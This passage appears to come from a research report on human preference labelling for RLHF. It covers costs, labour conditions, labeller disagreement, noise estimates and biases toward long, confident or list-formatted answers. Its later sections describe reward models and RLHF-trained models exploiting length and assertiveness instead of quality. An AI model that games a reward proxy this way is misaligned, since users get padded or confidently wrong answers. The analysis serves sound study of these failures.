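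The estimates for Scale and Surge total about $2.07 billion. If Zhu and Kang used similar numbers, a ratio of 3.1 would put the computing total at roughly $670 million. The ratio would fall to one if the sellers' customers had spent another $1.4 billion on computing for all the experiments and other models they ran or trained in 2024.

The labelling total also leaves out what some developers spend on labellers they hire directly, because it counts only sellers' revenue. Including this spending would increase the total. The estimate is therefore good evidence that human data was a major expense, comparable to the final training runs of well-known models, but the exact ratio is unreliable. There is also no separate figure for preference labels, because the revenue includes written answers, rubrics and everything else the companies sold.

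Zhu and Kang's growth figure is much less reliable. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the increase to Mercor's rapid growth. But Weinberg, in *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, reported sales of almost $400 million for what appears to be the first half of 2024. Since sales had nearly quadrupled, Scale alone must have sold about $100 million of data in the first half of 2023. An 88-fold rise from there would bring industry revenue to at least $8.8 billion in 2024, more than four times the combined estimates for Scale and Surge.

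The 88 may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny company that grows very fast can outweigh a large one. Hornstein reports in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor's revenue was only $10 million two years before its 2026 boom. This mistake would hardly affect the ratio of 3.1, because even $100 million of revenue for Mercor would have added only about 5% to the Scale and Surge total.

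Zhu and Kang also estimate that having people produce the training data for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 cost of its computing. They multiplied about 140,000 training examples by an assumed price of $100 each. The estimate is hypothetical because MiniMax didn't disclose what it paid, and developers can obtain such data from other models. Zhu and Kang note that even at $10 an example, the data would cost about three times as much as the computing.

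### Where the billion-dollar figure comes from

Articles about the industry often repeat the claim that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. For example, Heymans (2026) applies the figure to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in *The Ultimate AI Data Labeling Industry Overview (2026)* without giving a source.

One version of the spending claim comes from Labenz's introduction to the Labelbox interview of July 2025. Citing Sharma, he said that every leading Western laboratory was spending over $1 billion a year on training data. Labenz disclosed that Labelbox, which sells such data, was sponsoring the podcast. Sharma may well know what his customers spend, but he also benefits if other developers believe they are falling behind.

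Another version concerns two companies' plans. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and simulated work environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. It describes a similar figure for Anthropic, up to $1 billion over the following year, as a rumour. The original report appears to be Palazzolo's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*. These budgets include software environments as well as people's time, and they don't support a claim about every laboratory, still less one about spending on preference comparisons.

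Sellers' revenue provides a partial check on the $1 billion figure. Surge's estimated revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 averages about $100 million for each of its dozen large customers. A laboratory would have needed several suppliers of that size, or a large workforce of its own, to spend $1 billion. Spending then rose quickly. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature apparently from late 2025, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for the year, mostly from about five companies. It also says that no good statistics exist. If Mercor alone was selling at a rate of $3 billion a year by October 2026, $1 billion is plausible for its largest customers in 2026. However, the figure began as a seller's claim and a set of forecasts.

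### How working conditions affect the labels

High spending doesn't ensure careful judgement. The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 workers gives the most detailed account of ordinary workers' conditions. The researchers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks between April and July 2025. They interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Some rated search results or moderated content instead of comparing chatbot answers.

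People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages can't be taken as typical of the industry. A few are also inconsistent. For instance, the survey reports that 86% of workers worry about paying their bills, but the shares who worry often (63%) and sometimes (26%) add up to 89%. The researchers asked workers about the quality of their work but didn't test the labels. The survey is most useful for showing how bad conditions could produce bad labels.

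Time limits are one cause of careless work. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and the worker received no pay. A hurried labeller has good reason to judge by what is visible at a glance, such as length, layout or a confident tone, which can bias the labels as well as add noise.

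Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. One business specialist said that a reviewer with no background in the subject had marked down her answers. She also said that managers discouraged appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more tasks. Workers who can't appeal learn to give the answer they expect the reviewer to want. This makes labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, and any mistake the reviewers share becomes a bias in the data.

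Many workers also receive little preparation. About a quarter of respondents, and 56% of independent contractors, weren't paid for training, and 53% of all respondents weren't paid for the tests that qualify them for a project. Only 15% called their training highly effective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to pass along specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who can't follow the chemistry in an answer can still judge its grammar and tone, so the recorded preference may be for an answer that is well written but wrong.

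Well-paid experts report similar pressures. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* identifies the original as *You Could Be Next*, from The Verge and New York Magazine. A writer who used the name Katya joined a Mercor project with several hundred people, enjoyed the work and began saving for a flat. Two days later Mercor paused the project, and within days it was cancelled. On a later project she had to do nearly the same work and also write a prompt that would defeat the model, with no extra time and for $8 less an hour. Almost everyone the reporter interviewed described projects in which requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank.

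Sudden cancellations make it hard for labellers to build up experience with a set of instructions, and they encourage people to rush whenever work appears. Katya described workers on one project waiting for an announcement, then racing each other until the tasks ran out. Chris, a television writer, feared Mercor would remove him for being slow, so he switched off the company's monitoring software while reading instructions. When he ran over the time limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. If many workers do this, the recorded times will make an unrealistic limit look achievable, and managers will have no reason to relax it.

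### Careless work, fraud and hidden chatbot use

Workers under this pressure may click at random, pretend to be someone else or hand the task to a chatbot, and each of these affects the data differently.

Random clicks mostly add noise, and the extra labels needed to average it out can be expensive. When two answers are nearly equal in quality and a share f of labels is random, a developer needs about 1/(1 − f)² times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. If one label in five is random, the developer needs about 1.56 times as many (1/0.64), which effectively raises a price of $5.64 per comparison to $8.81. A worker who always picks the answer on the left has a similar effect if the software varies the order of the answers. If the order is fixed, that worker's labels bias the results toward the answers shown on the left.

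Fraud over identity or payment is harder to connect to label quality. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that people inside Mercor had manipulated bonus payments and that suspected North Korean contractors had joined its network. Mercor replied that it had recovered the fraudulent payments and that they had cost customers nothing. The reports raise doubts about how well Mercor checks who its experts are, but they don't show that these contractors gave worse labels. Even so, a developer that pays for a doctor's judgement gets poor value from someone with a false medical degree.

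Researchers have studied hidden chatbot use for longer. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. A larger follow-up put the share at around 30%, and found that asking workers not to use chatbots and making copying harder cut it by about half. Both studies concerned written summaries, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two short answers is already quick, so labellers may use chatbots less for that. They have more reason to use one when the answers are long or they must explain their choice.

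Experts use chatbots too. One retail specialist in the 凤凰网 feature had to write requests that a model would fail. As the time allowed for each request fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written and disguise it if it did. One case can't show how common this is, but staff at the labelling companies also described screening out AI-generated work as a constant struggle.

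All the companies in the feature forbid workers to use AI. They defended monitoring software as necessary to record hours accurately and prevent this kind of cheating. Mercor's program, Insightful, tracks activity on the worker's computer. If the worker doesn't type for a few minutes, it prompts them to confirm that they are still working. It can't track a second device, and Chris and the retail specialist switched it off.

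Companies also check the labels themselves. According to Sacra, Surge tracks each worker's trust score, agreement with other workers and accuracy on gold-standard items. These are tasks with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. If a worker must get at least 16 of 20 gold-standard comparisons right, someone who clicks at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing. Someone who reads half the pairs carefully, with 95% accuracy, and guesses on the rest has about a 32% chance, so the company has to keep testing to catch such workers reliably.

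Gold-standard items also need an agreed answer, so they work best on clear errors and are little use for checking how workers judge close calls. Checking workers against each other covers more of the data, but it can penalise an expert who correctly disagrees with several non-experts. Neither check is good at detecting chatbot use, because a capable chatbot will get most clear comparisons right and workers who rely on the same one will tend to agree. Their labels may look unusually good while carrying the chatbot's preferences into the data, and the developer will have paid several dollars for a judgement it could have bought from a language model for less than a cent.

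## Disagreement between labellers and inconsistency within them

Careful people often choose different answers, although labelling companies check workers against each other on the assumption that they would agree. When two labellers disagree, one may have made a mistake, they may value different things, or neither may have a settled view. All three cases appear in the database as conflicting votes. Buying more labels can't resolve the disagreement when labellers value different things or have no settled view.

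### How often two labellers agree

Two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 50% means no shared judgement. The most commonly cited rates are about 73% for OpenAI's InstructGPT and about 63% for Anthropic's early data. They aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure measures agreement among the labellers it hired, while Anthropic's measures agreement between crowdworkers and the company's own researchers, who may have wanted different things from an answer. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's crowdworkers were more careless.

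More recent agreement rates vary even more, partly because of ties. In *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way of building preference datasets, human labellers who could also declare a tie agreed on almost 80% of comparisons, above the 60–75% range that the paper uses for comparison. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and gave the same verdict 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Dropping every comparison in which either person declared a tie could raise the agreement rate to as much as 81% (44 out of 54), so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

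### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers showed people pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on the person's history. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

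The researchers responded by building and testing their reward model only on strong preferences. This and other filtering left 291 of the 972 original judgements, so each usable comparison cost about 3.3 times as much as each one collected.

Labellers can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But different labellers agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person apparently had a steady idea of what "similar" meant, but their ideas differed. Rating similarity is also a different task from choosing which answer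 is better, and people may do it more consistently.

### From no opinion to a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random replies when asked the same political question months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. The method assumes that each labeller has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth. Most research on disagreement concerns how to combine labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the labellers had a preference to capture.

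They place responses on a spectrum from no signal to a strong signal and sort them into four kinds. The examples below come from people who scored the same chatbot reply more than once.

| Kind of response | How it arises | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
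| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The labeller misreads the task or the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
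| Genuine preference | The labeller has a real view, which may still be forming | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To distinguish disagreement between labellers from inconsistency within them, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or check whether a labeller answers related items consistently. These tests don't show whether labellers interpret the question the same way. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the same scale.

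Ghafouri and colleagues ran some of these tests on two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with chatbots and score the replies on a slider that recorded values from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

PRISM checked how often the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to very similar material, and found 136 cases among 683 candidate pairs (19.9%). The prompts were identical in 135 of these cases, but the replies were identical in only 65. So in about half the cases, people were scoring different replies to the same prompt, which may well deserve different scores. A robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs gives a rate of 54.9%. Neither figure reliably estimates how often people contradict themselves.

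The strictest test left 44 cases in which the same person gave inconsistent scores to the same reply, with the same prompt and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, partly because they decided what counted as one by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They studied only inconsistent scores, so the 57% isn't a share of all labels.

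A person's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. PRISM participants saw up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a warmer one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores. Someone might give a reply 100 on one day and 50 on another but still prefer it to the same alternative both times. A comparison records only that preference.

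PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests for essentially the same thing in different words, and people's harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The rewording lowered the average score for the reactor request from 79.6 to 64.7, so wording can introduce bias as well as noise. In four other pairs, one request was supposed to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of responses scored it more than 15 points lower than the other. The evidence is limited, because it covers only seven pairs and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

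### What filtering out inconsistent labellers changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent labellers flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. They measured inconsistency for this purpose by sorting the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculating a ratio for each person and theme:

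inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the person's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for prompts on one theme are as scattered as scores for unrelated prompts.

Both headline numbers need qualification. The 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the labellers. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points. To compare verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The total, 28, is 18.7% of 150, the number of prompts usually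 given for PluriHarms, so the headline figure may combine the two counts. If it does, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. Noise alone should leave both halves with the same average. The direction of the difference matters more than its exact size, because it means that treating everyone's scores equally gives more lenient verdicts than using the consistent labellers alone.

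The consistent labellers were not necessarily right. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a harmless question about an executive's degree to a request for children's school records. A careful person might score them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, while someone who treats every privacy question as serious might give all five about 90. The second person can look more consistent because their scores vary less within the theme, even though they distinguish less between the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting labellers would produce a better reward model.

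Ghafouri and colleagues found that even labellers who pass attention checks are inconsistent, so inattention doesn't fully explain it. They also found that age, education, income, political views and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people were, so a developer couldn't use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent labellers.

### What noise costs

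A simple model shows how an agreement rate translates into a price. Assume that every comparison has a correct answer and that each labeller independently misses it with probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate, a, is:

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. The majority of three labellers is wrong when at least two are wrong, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. The table uses the estimate of $5.64 per comparison for Llama 2.

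| Agreement rate | Error with one label ($5.64) | Error with a majority of three ($16.92) | Error with a majority of five ($28.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 73% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

When labellers agree 63% of the time, a developer needs three labels per pair to reach roughly the accuracy that one label provides at 73% agreement. Reducing the error to 7% would take seven labels per pair, which would cost $39.48. Better instructions or more careful labellers may therefore be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than more labels per pair.

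A developer can also spend the money on new pairs, which cover more prompts. A labeller who errs on 16% of pairs does as much damage as one who clicks at random on 32%, so the earlier formula for random clicking applies here too. If two labellers agree on a fraction a of pairs, matching perfect labellers takes about 1/(2a − 1) times as many labels, which is 2.2 times as many at 73% agreement and 3.8 times at 63%.

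### When a majority vote doesn't help

These calculations fail if some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose 54% of pairs are ties, where labellers choose at random, and everyone agrees on the other 46%. The agreement rate is again 73%, but a majority vote is now no better than a single label, because both are right on the easy pairs and arbitrary on the ties. Real datasets probably fall between this extreme and the simple model, and the rising share of near ties in Llama 2's data suggests that a good deal of disagreement comes from close pairs.

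Labellers can also share a mistake, which cannot be detected from the agreement rate alone, because labellers who are wrong 84% of the time agree just as often as labellers who are wrong 16% of the time. The higher error rate could occur on a set of pairs in which the longer answer is usually worse but most people prefer it. A majority vote of three labellers would then be wrong 93% of the time.

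Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject the idea of a fixed error rate and estimate a separate one for each comparison. If p is the probability that people really prefer the recorded winner, and ε is the chance that something flipped the label, then:

P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Xu and colleagues estimate ε, the probability that a comparison's label is flipped, from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and how close their scores are. A comparison with an ε of one half has no effect on training. Above one half, the method can train the model towards the answer that the labeller rejected. This may correct predictable mistakes, but it could also overrule a labeller whose preference is unusual but sincere. The potential gain is substantial, as the paper cites earlier research in which a 10% increase in flipped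 labels could reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%.

### Noise estimates from 1.4% to 48%

Published estimates of noise differ so widely that they can't all be estimates of the same thing. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
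| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Their estimate is the share of samples flagged, and nobody checked whether those labels were wrong. The method can therefore count an unusual preference as noise, and it may miss a consistent bias, such as always choosing the longer answer, because that bias would be very easy to predict.

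The highest estimates may also reflect how the researchers prepared the data. Their method scores single answers, not pairs. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), so the 321,600 samples look like comparisons split into separate winners and losers. An average answer that beat a terrible one would then be labelled "good", and a similar answer that lost to an excellent one would be labelled "bad". Cleanlab could flag one of these labels as a likely error even if both labellers had chosen correctly. This would help explain why the estimates are 39% and 48% for the two datasets of comparisons, but below 7% for the three with scores for individual answers.

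The distinction matters in practice because Pan and colleagues set their method to leave out a share of the data equal to the estimated noise rate. On Anthropic's dataset, this would discard 39% of the samples, including any legitimate minority preferences among them.

Repeated labels offer a better way to separate error from disagreement. For example, people might repeat their own choices 68% of the time, as in the small three-day test, but agree with each other only 60% of the time. Two people with the same underlying preference would agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite preferences would agree 32% of the time by accident. A 60% agreement rate would then mean that their preferences differed on about 22% of pairs, with inconsistency causing the rest of the disagreement. A developer with only one label per pair can't make this calculation.

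### Whose preferences the labels represent

If people's preferences differ, the choice of labellers affects what a model learns. Zhang and colleagues report that only 115 people made the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that 28 of those people made most of them. Labels from so few people can be consistent and still represent the preferences of very few users.

PRISM recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries in an attempt to draw on a wider population. They included samples from the UK and the US that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023, many about personal values or controversial subjects. All the participants spoke English, however, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

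Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US. These shifts don't show that people in different regions want radically different chatbots, because changes in rank can exaggerate small differences in score, and random samples of 100 people were enough to rearrange the top ten models.

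Differences between individuals were larger and easier to interpret. In the US sample, people chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, though that was well above the 25% expected by chance.

The researchers also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for the population as a whole. When 100 white Americans chose, the average outcome was better than with a representative sample of 100 Americans, but non-white participants were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

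Zhang and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that reflected different values. The researchers placed these choices on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasis on economic and physical security to emphasis on self-expression.

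People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. A developer that recruited similar labellers from more countries would therefore miss much of the variety. The finding covers only two dimensions and 60 prompts, so it doesn't rule out larger national differences on other subjects.

Recruiting varied labellers doesn't help if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none with traditional values, or none that emphasised security. Someone who would have preferred such an answer couldn't choose it, so collecting more labels on the same answers wouldn't reveal the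 preference.

The researchers got more variety by asking a single model to write four answers that represented different values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The labellers earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

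### Disagreement as information

Many researchers argue that developers should model disagreement instead of trying to remove it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If 55% of labellers prefer the secular reply, the reward model will score it about 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning will make it more likely for every user, including the 45% who would have chosen the religious one. Majority voting hides the division even more, because a 6–4 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

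A developer could instead learn separate preferences for individuals or communities, or train a reward model to predict how opinion will divide. In PluriHarms, models of individual labellers predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. This is good evidence that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between people, although the study covered only American labellers and requests in English.

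*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers similar evidence for choices between answers. Its reward model, which takes account of the information a chatbot has stored about a user, predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose labels weren't used in training, compared with 59.6% for a language model used as a judge without special training. The ten people who returned after three days repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so some of the reward model's remaining errors may come from inconsistent labellers.

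Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should check whether a person has a stable preference before modelling it, though they don't object to modelling real differences. Checking for a stable preference requires a lot of data from each person. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and the median Community Alignment labeller made 67. From 19 choices, a developer can estimate how often someone prefers shorter answers, for example, only to within about 22 percentage points, and 67 choices reduce that margin to about 12.

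Checking for stability need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. More thorough testing, with reworded items and interviews, would add at least 50%. At $5.64 per comparison, repeating 5% of the Llama 2 comparisons would have cost Meta about $400,000.

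## Long, confident and familiar answers: what labellers reward by accident

Showing labellers the same comparison again can reveal who changes their mind, but not who consistently chooses the longer or more confident answer regardless of quality. Training can make this bias much stronger. The bias can appear in people's labels, in the reward model's scores or in the trained model's answers. Few studies check all three, and a bias at one stage doesn't always carry over to the next.

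### How much of the improvement was length

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the rise in reward came from the extra length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange dataset, taken from the question-and-answer sites, the preferred answer was the one with more reader votes. In RLCD, a language model was prompted for one good answer and one bad one, so no person judged the pair.

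The researchers grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group. An increase within a group can't come from much longer answers. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but the average rise within groups was only 0.02 points, or 2% of the total.

| Dataset | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
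|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The Stack Exchange model had less to gain from length, because its answers were already close to the maximum the researchers allowed.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a simple rule:

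reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This rule ignores the content of an answer, but models trained on it beat the original model about as often as models trained with a real reward model did.

The judges in these contests were language models set up to imitate human labellers, and they may favour long answers themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on length, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. The experiment shows that a better win rate after RLHF is weak evidence that the reward model has learned much about quality, but it doesn't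 show that people want only length.

### How a slight preference becomes a large change

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in the Stack Exchange data and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

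Reward models can detect length more easily than accuracy. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' predictions during training and found that the two answers in most comparisons kept nearly equal scores. When a model clearly favoured one answer, it usually chose the longer one, and this preference for length also accounted for the great majority of its confident mistakes.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best possible result of training is:

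π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's original probability grows or shrinks according to its reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the 55.7% preference for longer answers in the WebGPT labels, and two answers differ only in length. The longer one scores log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, points higher. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04, which makes the longer answer e^(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300, times as likely relative to the shorter one as it was before. A model that used to write each half the time would now write the longer one 99.7% of the time.

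Real training stops well short of this limit, but the calculation shows why a small bias towards longer answers matters. A possible remedy is to raise β, since tripling it to 0.12 would reduce the longer answer's share to 87%. When Singhal and colleagues made this change on WebGPT, the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, although the model's win rate against ordinary RLHF was only 45%.

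### Labellers miss more errors in confident answers

A confident tone can affect the labels more directly, by making mistakes harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving five language models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. In all, they judged 1,500 answers.

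The instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
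| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' error rate for these answers was 11 times the crowdworkers' rate, compared with less than twice for cautious answers. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a fixed 60p for each pair of answers, so careful checking lowered their hourly pay.

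The researchers' figures are uncertain. Each of the five styles (the other two were simple and complex language) had only about 60 of the 300 answers, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The wide gap between their judgements and the crowdworkers' is much stronger evidence than the exact error rates.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Tone may not have caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to penalise refusals much more heavily than confident mistakes.

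The evidence that labellers' bias toward confident answers carries over to trained models is preliminary. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. The companies used different data, starting models and training methods, so RLHF may not be the reason. Command's results show that a model can get good ratings without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

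### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Formatting, technical vocabulary and vagueness often occur with other features of an answer, so their effects are hard to separate. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated them by having GPT-4o rewrite answers. One version of an answer about exercise might be a plain sentence and the other a numbered list with the same content. GPT-4o rewrote both versions, so that traces of the rewriting wouldn't distinguish them. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the human verdict.

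Four reward models disagreed with the human verdict on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. When nothing else changed, people slightly disliked the five features (an average correlation of −0.12 between having more of the feature and winning), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36).

To find out where the difference came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers treat these as human choices, but the Skywork collection also contains labels produced by language models, so the percentages don't measure human preferences alone.

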